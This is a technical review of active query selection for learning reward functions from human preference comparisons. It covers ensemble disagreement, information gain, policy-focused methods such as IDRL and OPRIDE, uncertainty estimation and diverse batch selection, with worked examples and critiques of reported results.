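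People may not know how to label such clips. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to treat a clip that begins after the agent's death as average play, and to select "can't tell" only if they were truly confused. Without such a rule, different people could give conflicting labels. The models might then keep disagreeing, and the program would select more clips of the same kind.

Some strange clips need labels, particularly those that show a dangerous failure or a loophole the agent might exploit, so they should not all be screened out. It is safer to exclude clips with known recording faults and clips in which nothing relevant happens, then look at the highest-scoring pairs from the first few batches before paying people to judge them.

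A batch may also contain the same question many times. Suppose all ten strongly disputed pairs in the earlier example compare a hop with a shuffle. One answer might settle most of them, but the program scored all the pairs before it had any answers. The sessions of 100 or 200 queries that Lee and colleagues used could contain a lot of this repetition, though uncertainty sampling still did best on their task. Smaller batches reduce the problem because the ensemble can learn from each answer sooner, but people may have to wait while the models retrain.

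### Errors that confidence hides

Low uncertainty doesn't mean the model is right. If people would prefer the other clip in pair C, all three models are wrong in the same way, and neither disagreement nor entropy is likely to select the pair.

The maze in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* shows how this can happen. The agent was supposed to reach food at the top. Most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third of the maze went on to reach the food, so people's answers were consistent with rewarding either the food or the whole upper third. The learned reward covered the whole upper third, so the agent solved most of the maze but got no extra reward for continuing to the food. The members of an ensemble trained on the same trajectories could all learn this reward and show no disagreement about it.

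That paper's own measure of uncertainty has a related weakness. The variance of a region's reward measures how much the estimated values differ among the labelled trajectories that pass through the region. If only one labelled trajectory has visited a region, the variance is zero, so the upper confidence bound gives the region no bonus even though there is very little data about it.

Training reward models on more than the human answers can improve their predictions. Before choosing queries, Metcalf and colleagues train the reward models' internal representation to predict what happens next, using all of the agent's experience. One version raised PEBBLE's average score from 0.46 to 0.64. Both systems chose queries by disagreement, so a project can gain a lot from improving the reward model without changing the selection rule. The result doesn't show whether the queries themselves got better.

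Choosing some queries uniformly at random can reveal errors that the models make with high confidence. Suppose 10% of the pairs in the pool would expose an error that all the models share, and seven queries in each batch of 20 are chosen this way. The chance that at least one of the seven exposes the error is 52% in one batch, and the chance of exposing it within three batches is 89%. The answers can also show whether the models are overconfident. If people agree with only 70% of the predictions made with 90% confidence, the program shouldn't use those predictions as pseudo-labels.

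### Harder questions for people

Two clips of nearly equal quality may be a poor pair to show a person, even if the difference between them has been measured perfectly. If people pick the better clip 60% of the time, about 65 independent answers are needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If they pick it 90% of the time, three are enough. A wrong answer about a near-tie usually does the agent little harm because the clips are almost equally good, but each answer still uses part of the budget.

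A pair can also be uncertain because its clips leave out something a person needs to see. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on the video game Qbert, an agent trained with simulated labels eventually performed almost as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but an agent trained with human labels failed to beat the first level. They suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. The reward model may be uncertain about such clips too, and more such queries won't help unless people get longer clips or better instructions.

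*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao et al., 2024) tested selection rules with real people. Its platform collects labels from crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers see instructions and five example judgements, and the system discards labels from those who do badly on questions that experts have already answered.

The test used two fixed datasets, one of a four-legged robot in a maze and one of a hopping robot. For each selection rule, the researchers collected 100 human comparisons, trained a reward model on them and then trained agents with three random seeds. Disagreement and entropy selection both began with 20 random pairs. The program fitted its models to the human answers for those pairs, chose 40 more, refitted the models and chose the last 40. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

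| Dataset | Uniform | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 46.95 ± 11.91 | 64.43 ± 6.57 | 62.69 ± 7.51 |
| Hopper | 42.75 ± 5.27 | 63.28 ± 8.58 | 44.53 ± 6.83 |

On the hopping robot, disagreement beat uniform sampling by about 20 points, while entropy beat it by only about two. We would expect this if entropy spent many queries on pairs like A, which people find hard and which teach the models little. The result also differs from the simulated comparison by Lee and colleagues, where both rules did well. But Yuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, so the result is only suggestive.

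The hopping robot provides a more reliable comparison than the maze, whose results may contain a copying error. The maze's uniform and entropy scores also appear in the paper's main results for the same maze, with identical standard deviations, but the uniform score is listed there under a different learning algorithm.

Even that comparison is small. The three seeds show how much agent training varies, but each rule seems to have had only one set of 100 labels, and another set from the same rule might have given a noticeably different reward model. The datasets were also fixed, so the advantage may not carry over to an agent that learns online.

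Yuan and colleagues also found that, with examples and filtering, workers' agreement with experts on a driving task reached 98%. Those clips came from a separate experiment, so the figure doesn't show how accurately people compare pairs selected by disagreement. A project can measure this by showing a few selected pairs and a few uniform pairs to two people each. If agreement is much lower on the selected pairs, the advantage seen with simulated teachers may not carry over to people, and longer clips or a larger share of uniform queries would be worth trying.

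## Selecting by expected information and effect on the policy

Ensemble disagreement and entropy measure how unsure the reward model is about an answer. Information gain measures how much the answer is likely to teach it. Suppose an ensemble has $M$ reward models, and model $i$ gives a probability of $p_i$ that a person will prefer the first clip. The information gain is the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

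$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i).$$

For pairs A and C, all three models make the same prediction, so the two terms are equal and the gain is 0. For pair B, the predictions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit and the average entropy of the individual predictions is 0.65 bits, so the gain is about 0.35 bits.

This number is also the expected fall in uncertainty about which model is right. If the three models start out equally likely, that uncertainty is 1.58 bits. If the person then prefers the first clip in pair B, the models' probabilities become 7%, 33% and 60%, and the uncertainty falls to 1.23 bits. The opposite answer reverses the percentages, so the uncertainty again falls by 0.35 bits.

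### Questions a person can answer

Subtracting the second term removes questions that are hard for everyone, because the two terms cancel when every plausible reward function predicts a 50/50 choice. A query scores well only when each reward function predicts a fairly clear answer but they predict different ones. If one of those functions describes what the person wants, the person should find the choice fairly clear too. This depends on the formula for human answers being realistic, since a clip that is too short to judge can still have a high information gain.

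An older rule, volume removal, lacks this safeguard. It gives each candidate reward function a weight, and each answer multiplies that weight by the probability the function assigned to that answer. The program chooses the query expected to remove the most total weight. With equal starting weights, the expected share removed is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$.

| Pair | Predictions | Expected weight removed | Information gain |
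|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0 bits |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 50% | 0.35 bits |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 18% | 0 bits |

Volume removal rates A as highly as B, although either answer to A halves all three weights and so leaves the models' relative weights unchanged. Two identical clips would get the same top score. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) reports that volume removal often got stuck when tried on comparisons.

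B has the highest information gain and the highest ensemble disagreement, but the two measures can rank other pairs differently. Predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have a higher variance than predictions of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.7 (0.027 against 0.019), but a lower information gain (0.08 bits against 0.14). In the second set, two models are almost certain that the person will prefer the first clip. If the person chooses the second clip, the probability that the third model is correct rises from 33% to 94%.

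### Why the whole reward is more than the task needs

Researchers were choosing trajectory comparisons by their expected effect on a learner's beliefs before neural reward models became common. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), kept a probability distribution over policies rather than rewards. They assumed that an expert has a target policy and prefers the trajectory that looks more like it. Under one of their two query rules, the learner draws two policies from the distribution, runs both from the same starting state and asks the expert to compare the resulting trajectories if they differ enough. Under the other, it generates many such pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution most.

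In tests on four benchmark tasks with a simulated expert, these rules could be substantially more efficient than random queries. But the random queries came from policies drawn without regard to earlier answers, so the comparison reflects both a better pool of candidate queries and better selection from that pool.

Much of the later work learns rewards instead, partly because a reward function tends to carry over to a new environment better than a policy does. But information gain about the reward counts any reduction in uncertainty about it, including uncertainty about parts that can't affect what the agent does.

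Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person and has time for only four moves. It doesn't know how much the person likes apples, cherries, corn or pears, but it can ask for a rating of each. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. If it were trying to learn the whole reward, it would ask about all four.

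Their method, IDRL, finds such questions in two steps. It first draws several reward functions from its current beliefs and trains a policy for each. These candidate policies are the ones that could plausibly turn out to be best. From them, it picks the two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference in return is most uncertain. It then chooses the query $q$ whose answer $y$ gives the most information about that difference:

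$$q^* = \arg\max_q \; I\big(\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2);\, (q, y)\big),$$

where $\hat G(\pi)$ is the uncertain return of policy $\pi$. If the beliefs follow a bell curve, this means choosing the query that leaves the smallest variance in the difference.

Suppose the robot is uncertain about the value of each item, with a standard deviation of 2 for the apple, 2 for the corn and 5 for the cherry. The two routes differ by the apple's value minus the corn's, which has a variance of $4 + 4 = 8$ if the two values are independent. An exact rating of the apple reduces this variance to 4, while a rating of the cherry leaves it at 8, even though the cherry is the most uncertain item.

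Lindner and colleagues choose queries to learn how much two policies differ in return, rather than which policy is best. Tracking a distribution over all policies is rarely feasible, and trying to identify the best one could use queries to separate two policies that are almost equally good.

### Results for IDRL

The clearest results come from two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A fixed exploration policy that covered the whole corridor generated the candidate clips, and a simulated expert rated 20 of them. The table gives the regret, which is how far the trained policy's return fell short of the best available policy's.

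| Selection rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Uniform sampling and selection by information gain about the reward both spread queries over the whole corridor, so many queries covered places that mattered little for improving the policy. IDRL first selected clips near the start, then clips farther along the corridor as the policy improved. Its learned reward was accurate enough where it affected the policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

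IDRL's results are less clear with comparisons than with ratings. In a driving simulator with a simple reward, it did only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Lindner and colleagues then combined it with a neural reward model on eight standard robotics tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons and five runs per task. On average, agents learned good policies significantly faster with IDRL than with uniform sampling or ordinary information gain. IDRL did clearly better on the hopping robot, about the same on the two-legged walker, and worse than uniform sampling on the cheetah. It also added clips from the candidate policies to the pool, so some of its advantage may come from those clips.

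IDRL takes much longer to run than the other methods because it has to train extra policies. It took about 80 hours on the robotics runs, compared with 20 for the other methods, and about 40 hours on the corridor tasks, compared with two or three. The extra time may be worthwhile when an expert's time is scarce, but not when the expert would waste that time waiting for the next question.

### Treating some rewards as equal

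IDRL treats two reward functions as different only if they disagree about which policy is better. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function $f(R, R')$ that scores how alike two rewards are in their effects. The program then chooses the query $Q$ that should leave the remaining plausible rewards as alike as possible:

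$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{R, R'}\, f(R, R')\Big],$$

where $q$ is the person's answer and $R$ and $R'$ are two independent draws from the beliefs that follow it. Ordinary information gain is a special case, in which $f$ depends on how probable the exact parameters are rather than on what the reward does.

Suppose three reward functions, X, Y and Z, are equally likely. X and Y rank all trajectories in the robot's future workplace identically, while Z ranks them differently. One query would separate Z from the other two, and another would separate X from the other two. If answers are always reliable, each query has an information gain of 0.92 bits. After the first query, all remaining rewards agree on the ranking of workplace trajectories, but after the second, there is a two-in-three chance that Y and Z both remain, and they rank workplace trajectories differently.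 Ellis and colleagues' rule would choose the first query, provided $f$ compares rankings in the workplace.

They tested three versions of $f$. One asks how well each reward predicts the answers that the other would give, another compares how the rewards rank a set of trajectories, and the third uses an existing measure of distance between rewards called EPIC. In every test, the program asked questions in one setting and the researchers checked the learned reward in another:

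- In an artificial task with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- In a simulated feeding task, the program asked about one model of robot arm, and the researchers tested the reward on another.
- In a writing task, the program compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, and the test used comments from a philosophy forum.

With simulated answers, about 95% of which matched the true reward, the new rules beat information gain in all three tests. On the writing task, the version aimed at predicting answers also scored best on the ranking measure, so optimising for a measure doesn't always give the best score on it. Ellis and colleagues evaluated the rewards directly and trained no policies. Their method also relies on reward models with few parameters, and they leave neural networks to future work.

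### What goes unlabelled

Policy-focused selection deliberately leaves some behaviour unlabelled. In the food example, the robot never learns whether the person likes pears. If someone later removes a wall or gives the robot more time, the best route may go past the pear, and the labels will not help the robot decide whether to take it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, because they designed it to find a good policy in a single environment.

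A change in the policy can cause the same problem even in a fixed environment. The candidate policies determine which regions count as relevant, and early candidates come from a poor reward model. On the swimmer task, regret was more than three times as high when the program chose its candidates once and never updated them. If all the candidates avoid a useful region because the model underestimates its reward, the difference between their returns doesn't depend on that region, so IDRL's selection rule doesn't favour queries about it. As with stratified sampling, overestimates are easier to correct, but only if the program updates the candidates before the budget runs out.

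Drawing queries from the agent's recent trajectories also concentrates labels on relevant behaviour. However, IDRL can select queries about a policy the agent has not adopted, as long as that policy is among the candidates. This covers more of the policies the agent might later adopt, but it requires extra training.

Ellis and colleagues' method leaves the designer to decide which situations to cover. When $f$ compares rewards on a set of trajectories from the future workplace, the program chooses queries to resolve differences that show up in that set. If the set contains no emergencies, disagreements that would matter only in an emergency may go unresolved. A project that expects to reuse its reward model should therefore include a wide range of situations in the set, or spend part of the budget on uniform queries.

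### Active selection in a fixed dataset

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) compared selection rules on fixed datasets in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They first checked whether standard datasets could show that one set of labels was better than another, by replacing the true reward with zero or a constant and training agents as usual. On one hopping-robot dataset, the constant reward gave a return of 1,193, compared with 1,152 for the true reward. The training algorithm can do well on such data by imitating the recorded behaviour, so a high score doesn't show that the reward model learned anything.

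They therefore focused on five datasets where an uninformative reward clearly hurt performance. A simulated teacher answered the queries, the first of which were randomly chosen pairs. The smaller maze used 10 queries in total and the cheetah used 200. The table gives scores averaged over three runs, where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward. Both active rules in the table use ensembles.

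| Task | Random | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Cheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Shin and colleagues recommend disagreement and write that it beat random queries on all five tasks, but in their results random queries did better on traffic merging. Information gain has the highest average, 102 against 98 for disagreement and 87 for random queries. That lead comes entirely from the kitchen task, where the unscaled score with the true reward was only 0.3, so a tiny difference in score becomes a large percentage. Without that task, information gain averages 88, slightly below random queries. With three runs per task, these results give no good reason to prefer information gain to disagreement.

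How the program estimated uncertainty made a larger difference. Shin and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to get varied predictions. With dropout, selecting by disagreement averaged 72 and selecting by information gain averaged 69, both well below random queries, so neither formula made up for the poor uncertainty estimates.

Their other experiments concern how much of the desired behaviour a fixed dataset must contain. They taught an agent to circle an open maze counter-clockwise using recordings of it moving between random points, although no recording contained a complete circuit. People compared short segments, and the learned reward let the training algorithm join useful pieces together. The dataset therefore doesn't need a complete example of the behaviour, as long as it contains the parts.

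### OPRIDE

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, also select from a fixed dataset, but they focus on the policy. Their program trains several reward models and then a value function for each one. A value function estimates how much reward a good policy could still earn from a given state. The program chooses the pair of trajectories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that maximises

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|,$$

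where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value functions. Suppose one function values the trajectories at 10 and 4, while another values them at 5 and 9. The score is $|5 - (-5)| = 10$. If the second function had given 5 and −1 instead, the score would be 0, because both functions would put the first trajectory ahead by 6.

The score can also be high when both functions assign the same trajectory the higher value. For example, if one function assigns two trajectories values of 20 and 4 and the other assigns them 6 and 4, the score is 14, but the person's answer may not show which function is closer to the truth. OPRIDE's formula does not account for this, unlike information gain.

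With only 10 queries per task, OPRIDE's individual scores on ten robot-arm tasks average about 67, though the paper prints an average of 65.3. IDRL averaged 57, and Shin and colleagues' method with disagreement averaged 30. On six maze tasks for the ant robot, OPRIDE averaged 57, IDRL 53, and Shin and colleagues' method 27. Each result comes from five runs.

OPRIDE also changes how the agent trains, by giving less weight to future rewards where the value functions disagree. To isolate the effect of query selection, Yang and colleagues kept this training method and changed only how queries were selected.

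| Task | Random | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Pressing a button | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Closing a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Closing a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |

The comparison of OPRIDE's query-selection rule with two others is some of the best evidence for policy-focused selection, because only the rule changed. The average was 58 with random queries, 57 with disagreement and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. About two thirds of the gain over random queries came from the peg-insertion and sweeping tasks, and the gain on the button-pressing task was negligible.

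On the sweeping task, an agent trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 29.0, so ten random queries had added nothing useful. On a pushing task, zero reward scored 57.5, OPRIDE 59.1, and Shin and colleagues' method 10.6. A reward model fitted to labels from ten badly chosen queries can thus be worse than no reward. Comparisons on a fixed dataset should include a zero-reward agent.

### Getting usable uncertainty from a neural network

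Estimating information gain requires a set of plausible reward models. These are easy to sample when the reward model has only a few weights, but a neural network has thousands of parameters or more, and training a separate network for each sample is slow. An ensemble of five networks represents the range of plausible models only roughly.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty along only a few directions in the reward network's parameter space. Their method, PreferenceEKF, briefly trains the network on a small set of labels and records how the parameters move. It then finds the 200 directions that best describe this movement and assumes that all later learning happens along them. For a cheetah with 17 measurements per state, their standard network has about 5,400 parameters. A table relating the uncertainty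 in each parameter to that in every other would have about 29 million entries, compared with 40,000 for the 200 directions.

After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the estimate and its uncertainty. The filter is a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, and it uses only the latest answer rather than retraining on earlier ones. The program then draws 100 reward models from the updated distribution to calculate information gain.

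Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks, with 60 simulated answers each and 12 runs per task. Models using it predicted answers to new queries at least as well as models using four other ways of estimating uncertainty. It was about five times as fast as an ensemble and over 40 times as fast as the slowest alternative, which is useful when a person is waiting for the next question.

The same experiments support information gain more clearly than Shin and colleagues' results do. Zhou and Biyik compared it with disagreement and entropy, and it was the only rule that matched or beat random queries under all five uncertainty methods. But better predictions didn't lead to better agents when they trained policies on the learned rewards. All the active methods had similar returns, equal to or slightly below those from the true reward.

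PreferenceEKF also assumes that the plausible rewards cluster around a single best estimate. This suits one person with consistent preferences. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd, none of the methods predicted the labels well.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a Laplace approximation, as Lindner and colleagues did in their neural version of IDRL. After training, the program measures how sharply the loss rises as each parameter moves away from its fitted value. If the loss barely changes, the parameter is uncertain, because many other values would fit the labels almost equally well. The program then treats the plausible parameters as a bell curve around the fitted values, narrower where the loss rises more steeply. Cercola and colleagues do this only for the last layer of the network,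 which has about 512 parameters in their language-model experiment.

One form of duelling Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward model at random and picks the response that the model rates highest. It then chooses a second response, which can be another strong one or the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. A setting $\alpha$ mixes these two criteria, from 0 for uncertainty alone to 1 for strength alone. At every setting, a plausible reward model rates at least one response in each pair highly, so the labels concentrate on good behaviour.

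Cercola and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 70 million parameters, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. With 1,400 comparisons and three runs, the learned reward model's accuracy on new pairs was between 57.7% and 59.7% across five settings of $\alpha$, with no clear pattern, and 56.1% with random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for random pairs. The size of this second gap is unreliable because the test was a single run and random pairs did worse than they had with fewer comparisons. They did not test whether the language model itself gave better responses.

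### Asking about what a demonstration left out

Sometimes a project's team already knows which parts of the reward are uncertain. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use such gaps to choose queries.

Their program first sorts the task's features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those that are irrelevant. It uses patterns in the demonstrations to separate the first two groups and a language model to identify the third. In the coffee example, the person might teach distance to the laptop well and neglect distance to people, while distance to an apple on the table is irrelevant. The program then edits its initial beliefs about the reward by keeping what it learned about the laptop,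 discarding its estimate for people and assuming that the apple's weight is close to zero.

The program then chooses pairs by ordinary information gain. Distance to people is now the main source of uncertainty, so the most informative pairs are those whose trajectories differ in it. Without the edit, the program would start with a confident but wrong estimate from the demonstrations and use its first queries to correct it.

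The robot also tells the person which features to focus on when answering. The reward model then assumes that only those features influenced the choice. If the person is told to focus on the robot's distance from people but still reacts to the laptop, the model will attribute that reaction to the distance from people.

In two simulated scenes with a robot arm and ten initial demonstrations, the edited beliefs improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. The simulated person followed the robot's explanations perfectly, though real people may not. But in a user study, the edited beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than separately.

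The method depends on the language model sorting the features correctly. If the model wrongly marks a feature as irrelevant, the program starts with a strong prior that the feature's weight is near zero and is unlikely to choose queries that test it. The explanation makes this worse by directing the person's attention elsewhere. A few queries without an explanation, drawn from pairs that differ in the supposedly irrelevant features, would give people a chance to reveal the mistake.

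## Choosing a batch that is not redundant

A program that sends queries in batches has to choose each batch before any of its queries are answered, so the queries with the highest individual scores may be nearly identical.

Choosing the queries that are most informative individually can give a worse batch than choosing queries that complement each other. Suppose four reward functions, W, X, Y and Z, are equally likely, and people's answers are always reliable. A query that separates W and X from Y and Z gives 1 bit of information. A copy of that query also gives 1 bit by itself, but asking both still gives only 1 bit in total. A query that separates W from the other three gives 0.81 bits by itself, but asking it together with the original query gives 1.5 bits.

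Repeating a question has some value if people make mistakes. For pair B, where the three models predicted 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a second independent answer adds 0.22 bits, compared with 0.35 for the first.

A program could score whole batches instead of single queries, but there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose 10 queries from 200 candidates. Kaufmann and colleagues give the amount of computation required as the reason that few systems try to select diverse batches. Practical methods instead choose queries that look different from one another, assuming that they will provide different information.

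### Greedy k-centre selection

K-centre selection tries to leave no candidate far from a selected one. The greedy version works like this:

1. Select a starting candidate, either at random or because it has a high score.
2. For every other candidate, find the distance to the nearest selected one.
3. Select the candidate for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

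Suppose six candidates lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20 on a line, and the batch holds three. If the program starts with the candidate at 0, it next selects the farthest one, at 20. The candidates at 1, 2, 10 and 11 are now 1, 2, 10 and 9 away from the nearest selected one, so the program selects the one at 10. Every remaining candidate is then within 2 of the batch. If the candidates at 0, 1 and 2 had the highest scores, selecting by score alone would fill the batch with those three and leave the candidate at 20 a distance of 18 from the batch.

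The best choice here is 1, 20 and either 10 or 11, which puts every point within 1 of a chosen one. For any ordinary measure of distance, the largest gap left by the greedy method is at most twice the smallest possible. The program can also count queries from earlier batches as already selected, which keeps new queries away from old ones.

However, the candidate at 20 may be a broken rollout, such as one where a simulator fault throws the robot across the room. K-centre selection picks it because nothing else is nearby, so the method favours outliers as well as variety. If a pool of 1,000 clips contains two that are broken in different ways, a batch of three could include both. A program could remove clips with known faults and also require every selected clip to have a few close neighbours, but the neighbour rule would exclude a lone success too. Outliers may be one reason coverage sampling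 did no better than uniform sampling in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

### Medoids and successive elimination

An early study of batches, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, starts with the highest-scoring queries and then thins them out. It describes each query by the difference between the features of its two trajectories, such as speed and distance to other vehicles in a driving task. The program scores 500,000 random pairs, keeps the best 200 and reduces them to a batch of 10 in one of three ways:

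- **Medoid selection** groups the 200 queries into 10 clusters and takes the medoid of each, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the others. The average of a cluster might not match any real query, but a medoid always does.
- **Boundary medoid selection** keeps only the queries on the outer edge of the group, then clusters those and takes the medoids. This tends to put the selected queries farther apart.
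- **Successive elimination** finds the two queries that are closest together and drops the one with the lower score. It repeats this until 10 are left.

Suppose the candidates at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20 have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. Successive elimination drops 1 because 0 is next to it and has a higher score. It then drops 10 in favour of 11, and 2 in favour of 0, which leaves 0, 11 and 20. The candidate at 20 remains despite having the lowest score, so this method can also keep outliers.

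On an artificial task with noisy simulated answers, all three methods were significantly better than taking the ten highest-scoring queries, and successive elimination was significantly better than medoid selection. Choosing queries one at a time did even better. On five other tasks, the batch methods were hard to tell apart, except that successive elimination did best at getting a car up a hill and at tossing a ball.

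The clearest benefit of batches was speed. Choosing queries one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per query, compared with about 4 to 6 seconds in batches. Part of this difference arose because the batch versions searched a fixed list of pairs, while the one-at-a-time version constructed each pair.

The study also proves that successive elimination, given enough extra queries, makes nearly as much progress as the best one-at-a-time strategy. With batches of 10, the bound guarantees 90% of that progress using 23 times as many queries. The proof assumes that nine of the ten queries in each batch contribute nothing. It applies equally to a batch of the ten highest-scoring queries, so it gives no theoretical reason to prefer the diverse batch.

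These methods are now mainly of historical interest because they relied on hand-written features and scored queries by volume removal, the older rule that gives two identical clips a top score. In a study with ten people, about 70 queries from successive elimination were enough to learn sensible driving, but the researchers didn't test any other selection rule with people. Their suggestion to start with small batches and enlarge them later is still useful, because early answers change the reward model most.

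### DUO

All three methods are hybrids that first shortlist queries by uncertainty and then choose a diverse batch from the shortlist. The size of the shortlist determines how much each stage matters. For a batch of 10, a shortlist of 10 leaves the second stage with nothing to choose between, while if the shortlist contains the whole pool, the uncertainty filter has no effect.

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), short for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, adds a preliminary stage that favours trajectories the current policy is likely to produce. For each stored trajectory, the program adds up $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. It draws trajectories in proportion to how far their totals exceed the average, and never draws those below it. Suppose five trajectories have totals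 of −100, −110, −150, −170 and −170. The average is −140, so the program draws the first 57% of the time and the second 43% of the time. Unlike a pool of only recent trajectories, the selection can include an old trajectory that the agent might still produce.

The program cuts random clips from these trajectories and pairs them. It discards a pair if every reward model in the ensemble predicts that people will prefer the same clip, then ranks the rest by range, the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probabilities. Pair B has a range of 0.8. A pair with predictions of 0.55, 0.9 and 0.95 has a range of 0.4, but the program discards it because all three models predict a preference for the first clip. A pair with predictions of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6 stays, despite a range of only 0.15.

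In the final stage, the program computes the difference in predicted reward between the two clips at each step. It clusters the resulting sequences with k-means and selects the query nearest each centre. It sets the number of clusters with the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another would bring the queries only slightly closer to their centres. The number of queries therefore varies between sessions, and if the uncertain pairs all look alike, the program selects fewer queries and saves the rest of the budget for later.

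Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE and four of its extensions, including SURF, RUNE and QPA, on seven simulated tasks, with a simulated teacher and five runs per task. DUO reached higher final performance than the other methods on five tasks, was slightly behind QPA on the cheetah-running task and matched the others at opening a door. It learned the door task faster, using only about 2,760 queries, while the other methods used nearly all the queries they were allowed (5,000 in the text, but 4,000 in a figure).

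DUO's queries also continued later into training, which could help by itself. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' queries over a similar period on the four-legged robot, those methods improved, but DUO still did better. Removing any of the three stages made the results worse. These results are stronger evidence for a diversity filter than those of Lee and colleagues, whose hybrids lost to uncertainty sampling alone. However, DUO measures diversity differently and starts from a more relevant pool.

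In a small test, one person who already knew the task answered 150 queries chosen by DUO and 150 chosen by PEBBLE to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot succeeded in all ten evaluations when trained with DUO but could hardly stand when trained with PEBBLE.

### What counts as different

A batch can be diverse by one measure and repetitive by another. The table shows how four common measures would treat some simple cases.

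| What the program compares | Looks like a near-copy | Looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Raw states | Clips with almost the same positions at the same moments | The same gait recorded half a stride later |
| Learned features | Clips to which a network gives similar internal values | Clips that differ in ways the network has learned to represent |
| Predicted return | A fast, wobbly walk and a slow, steady one with equal predicted returns | Two similar walks that the reward model scores differently |
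| Differences within each pair | Two pairs that involve the same trade-off | Two pairs that involve different trade-offs |

Raw states are available from the start and don't depend on the reward model. But there are many ways to fail, and most look different from one another in the raw states. Feng and colleagues expect a measure based on raw states to fill batches with varied examples of bad behaviour, which they think would help training very little.

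The way a network was trained determines what its learned features capture. If it was trained to predict the robot's next state, its features probably represent posture and speed, whether or not people care about them. If it was trained only on preference labels, its features may ignore any quality that the labeled comparisons did not test.

Predicted return reduces each clip to one number, so it misses the same differences as strata of predicted return.

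Comparing the differences within pairs suits preference learning best, because the answer to a query depends on how its two clips differ. These differences can be measured in at least two ways, by features or by predicted reward. Suppose one query asks people to choose between a fast robot and a slow one, and another between a steady robot and a wobbly one. The feature differences for speed and steadiness are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a program that compares features treats the queries as different. If the reward model currently gives speed and steadiness equal weight, and each advantage lasts for the whole clip, the sequences of reward differences are identical. DUO would then put both queries in the same cluster and might ask only one of them.

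Reward differences keep information about timing, though. In a two-step clip, an advantage of 2 on the first step gives (2, 0) and an advantage of 2 on the second gives (0, 2), whereas features summed over the clip could be the same for both. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may ignore some features. It also makes behaviour look redundant when the reward model wrongly scores it as equal.

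Swapping the two clips in a pair reverses the sign of every difference between them but doesn't change the query. A program that compares these differences directly could therefore treat the same query as two very different ones.

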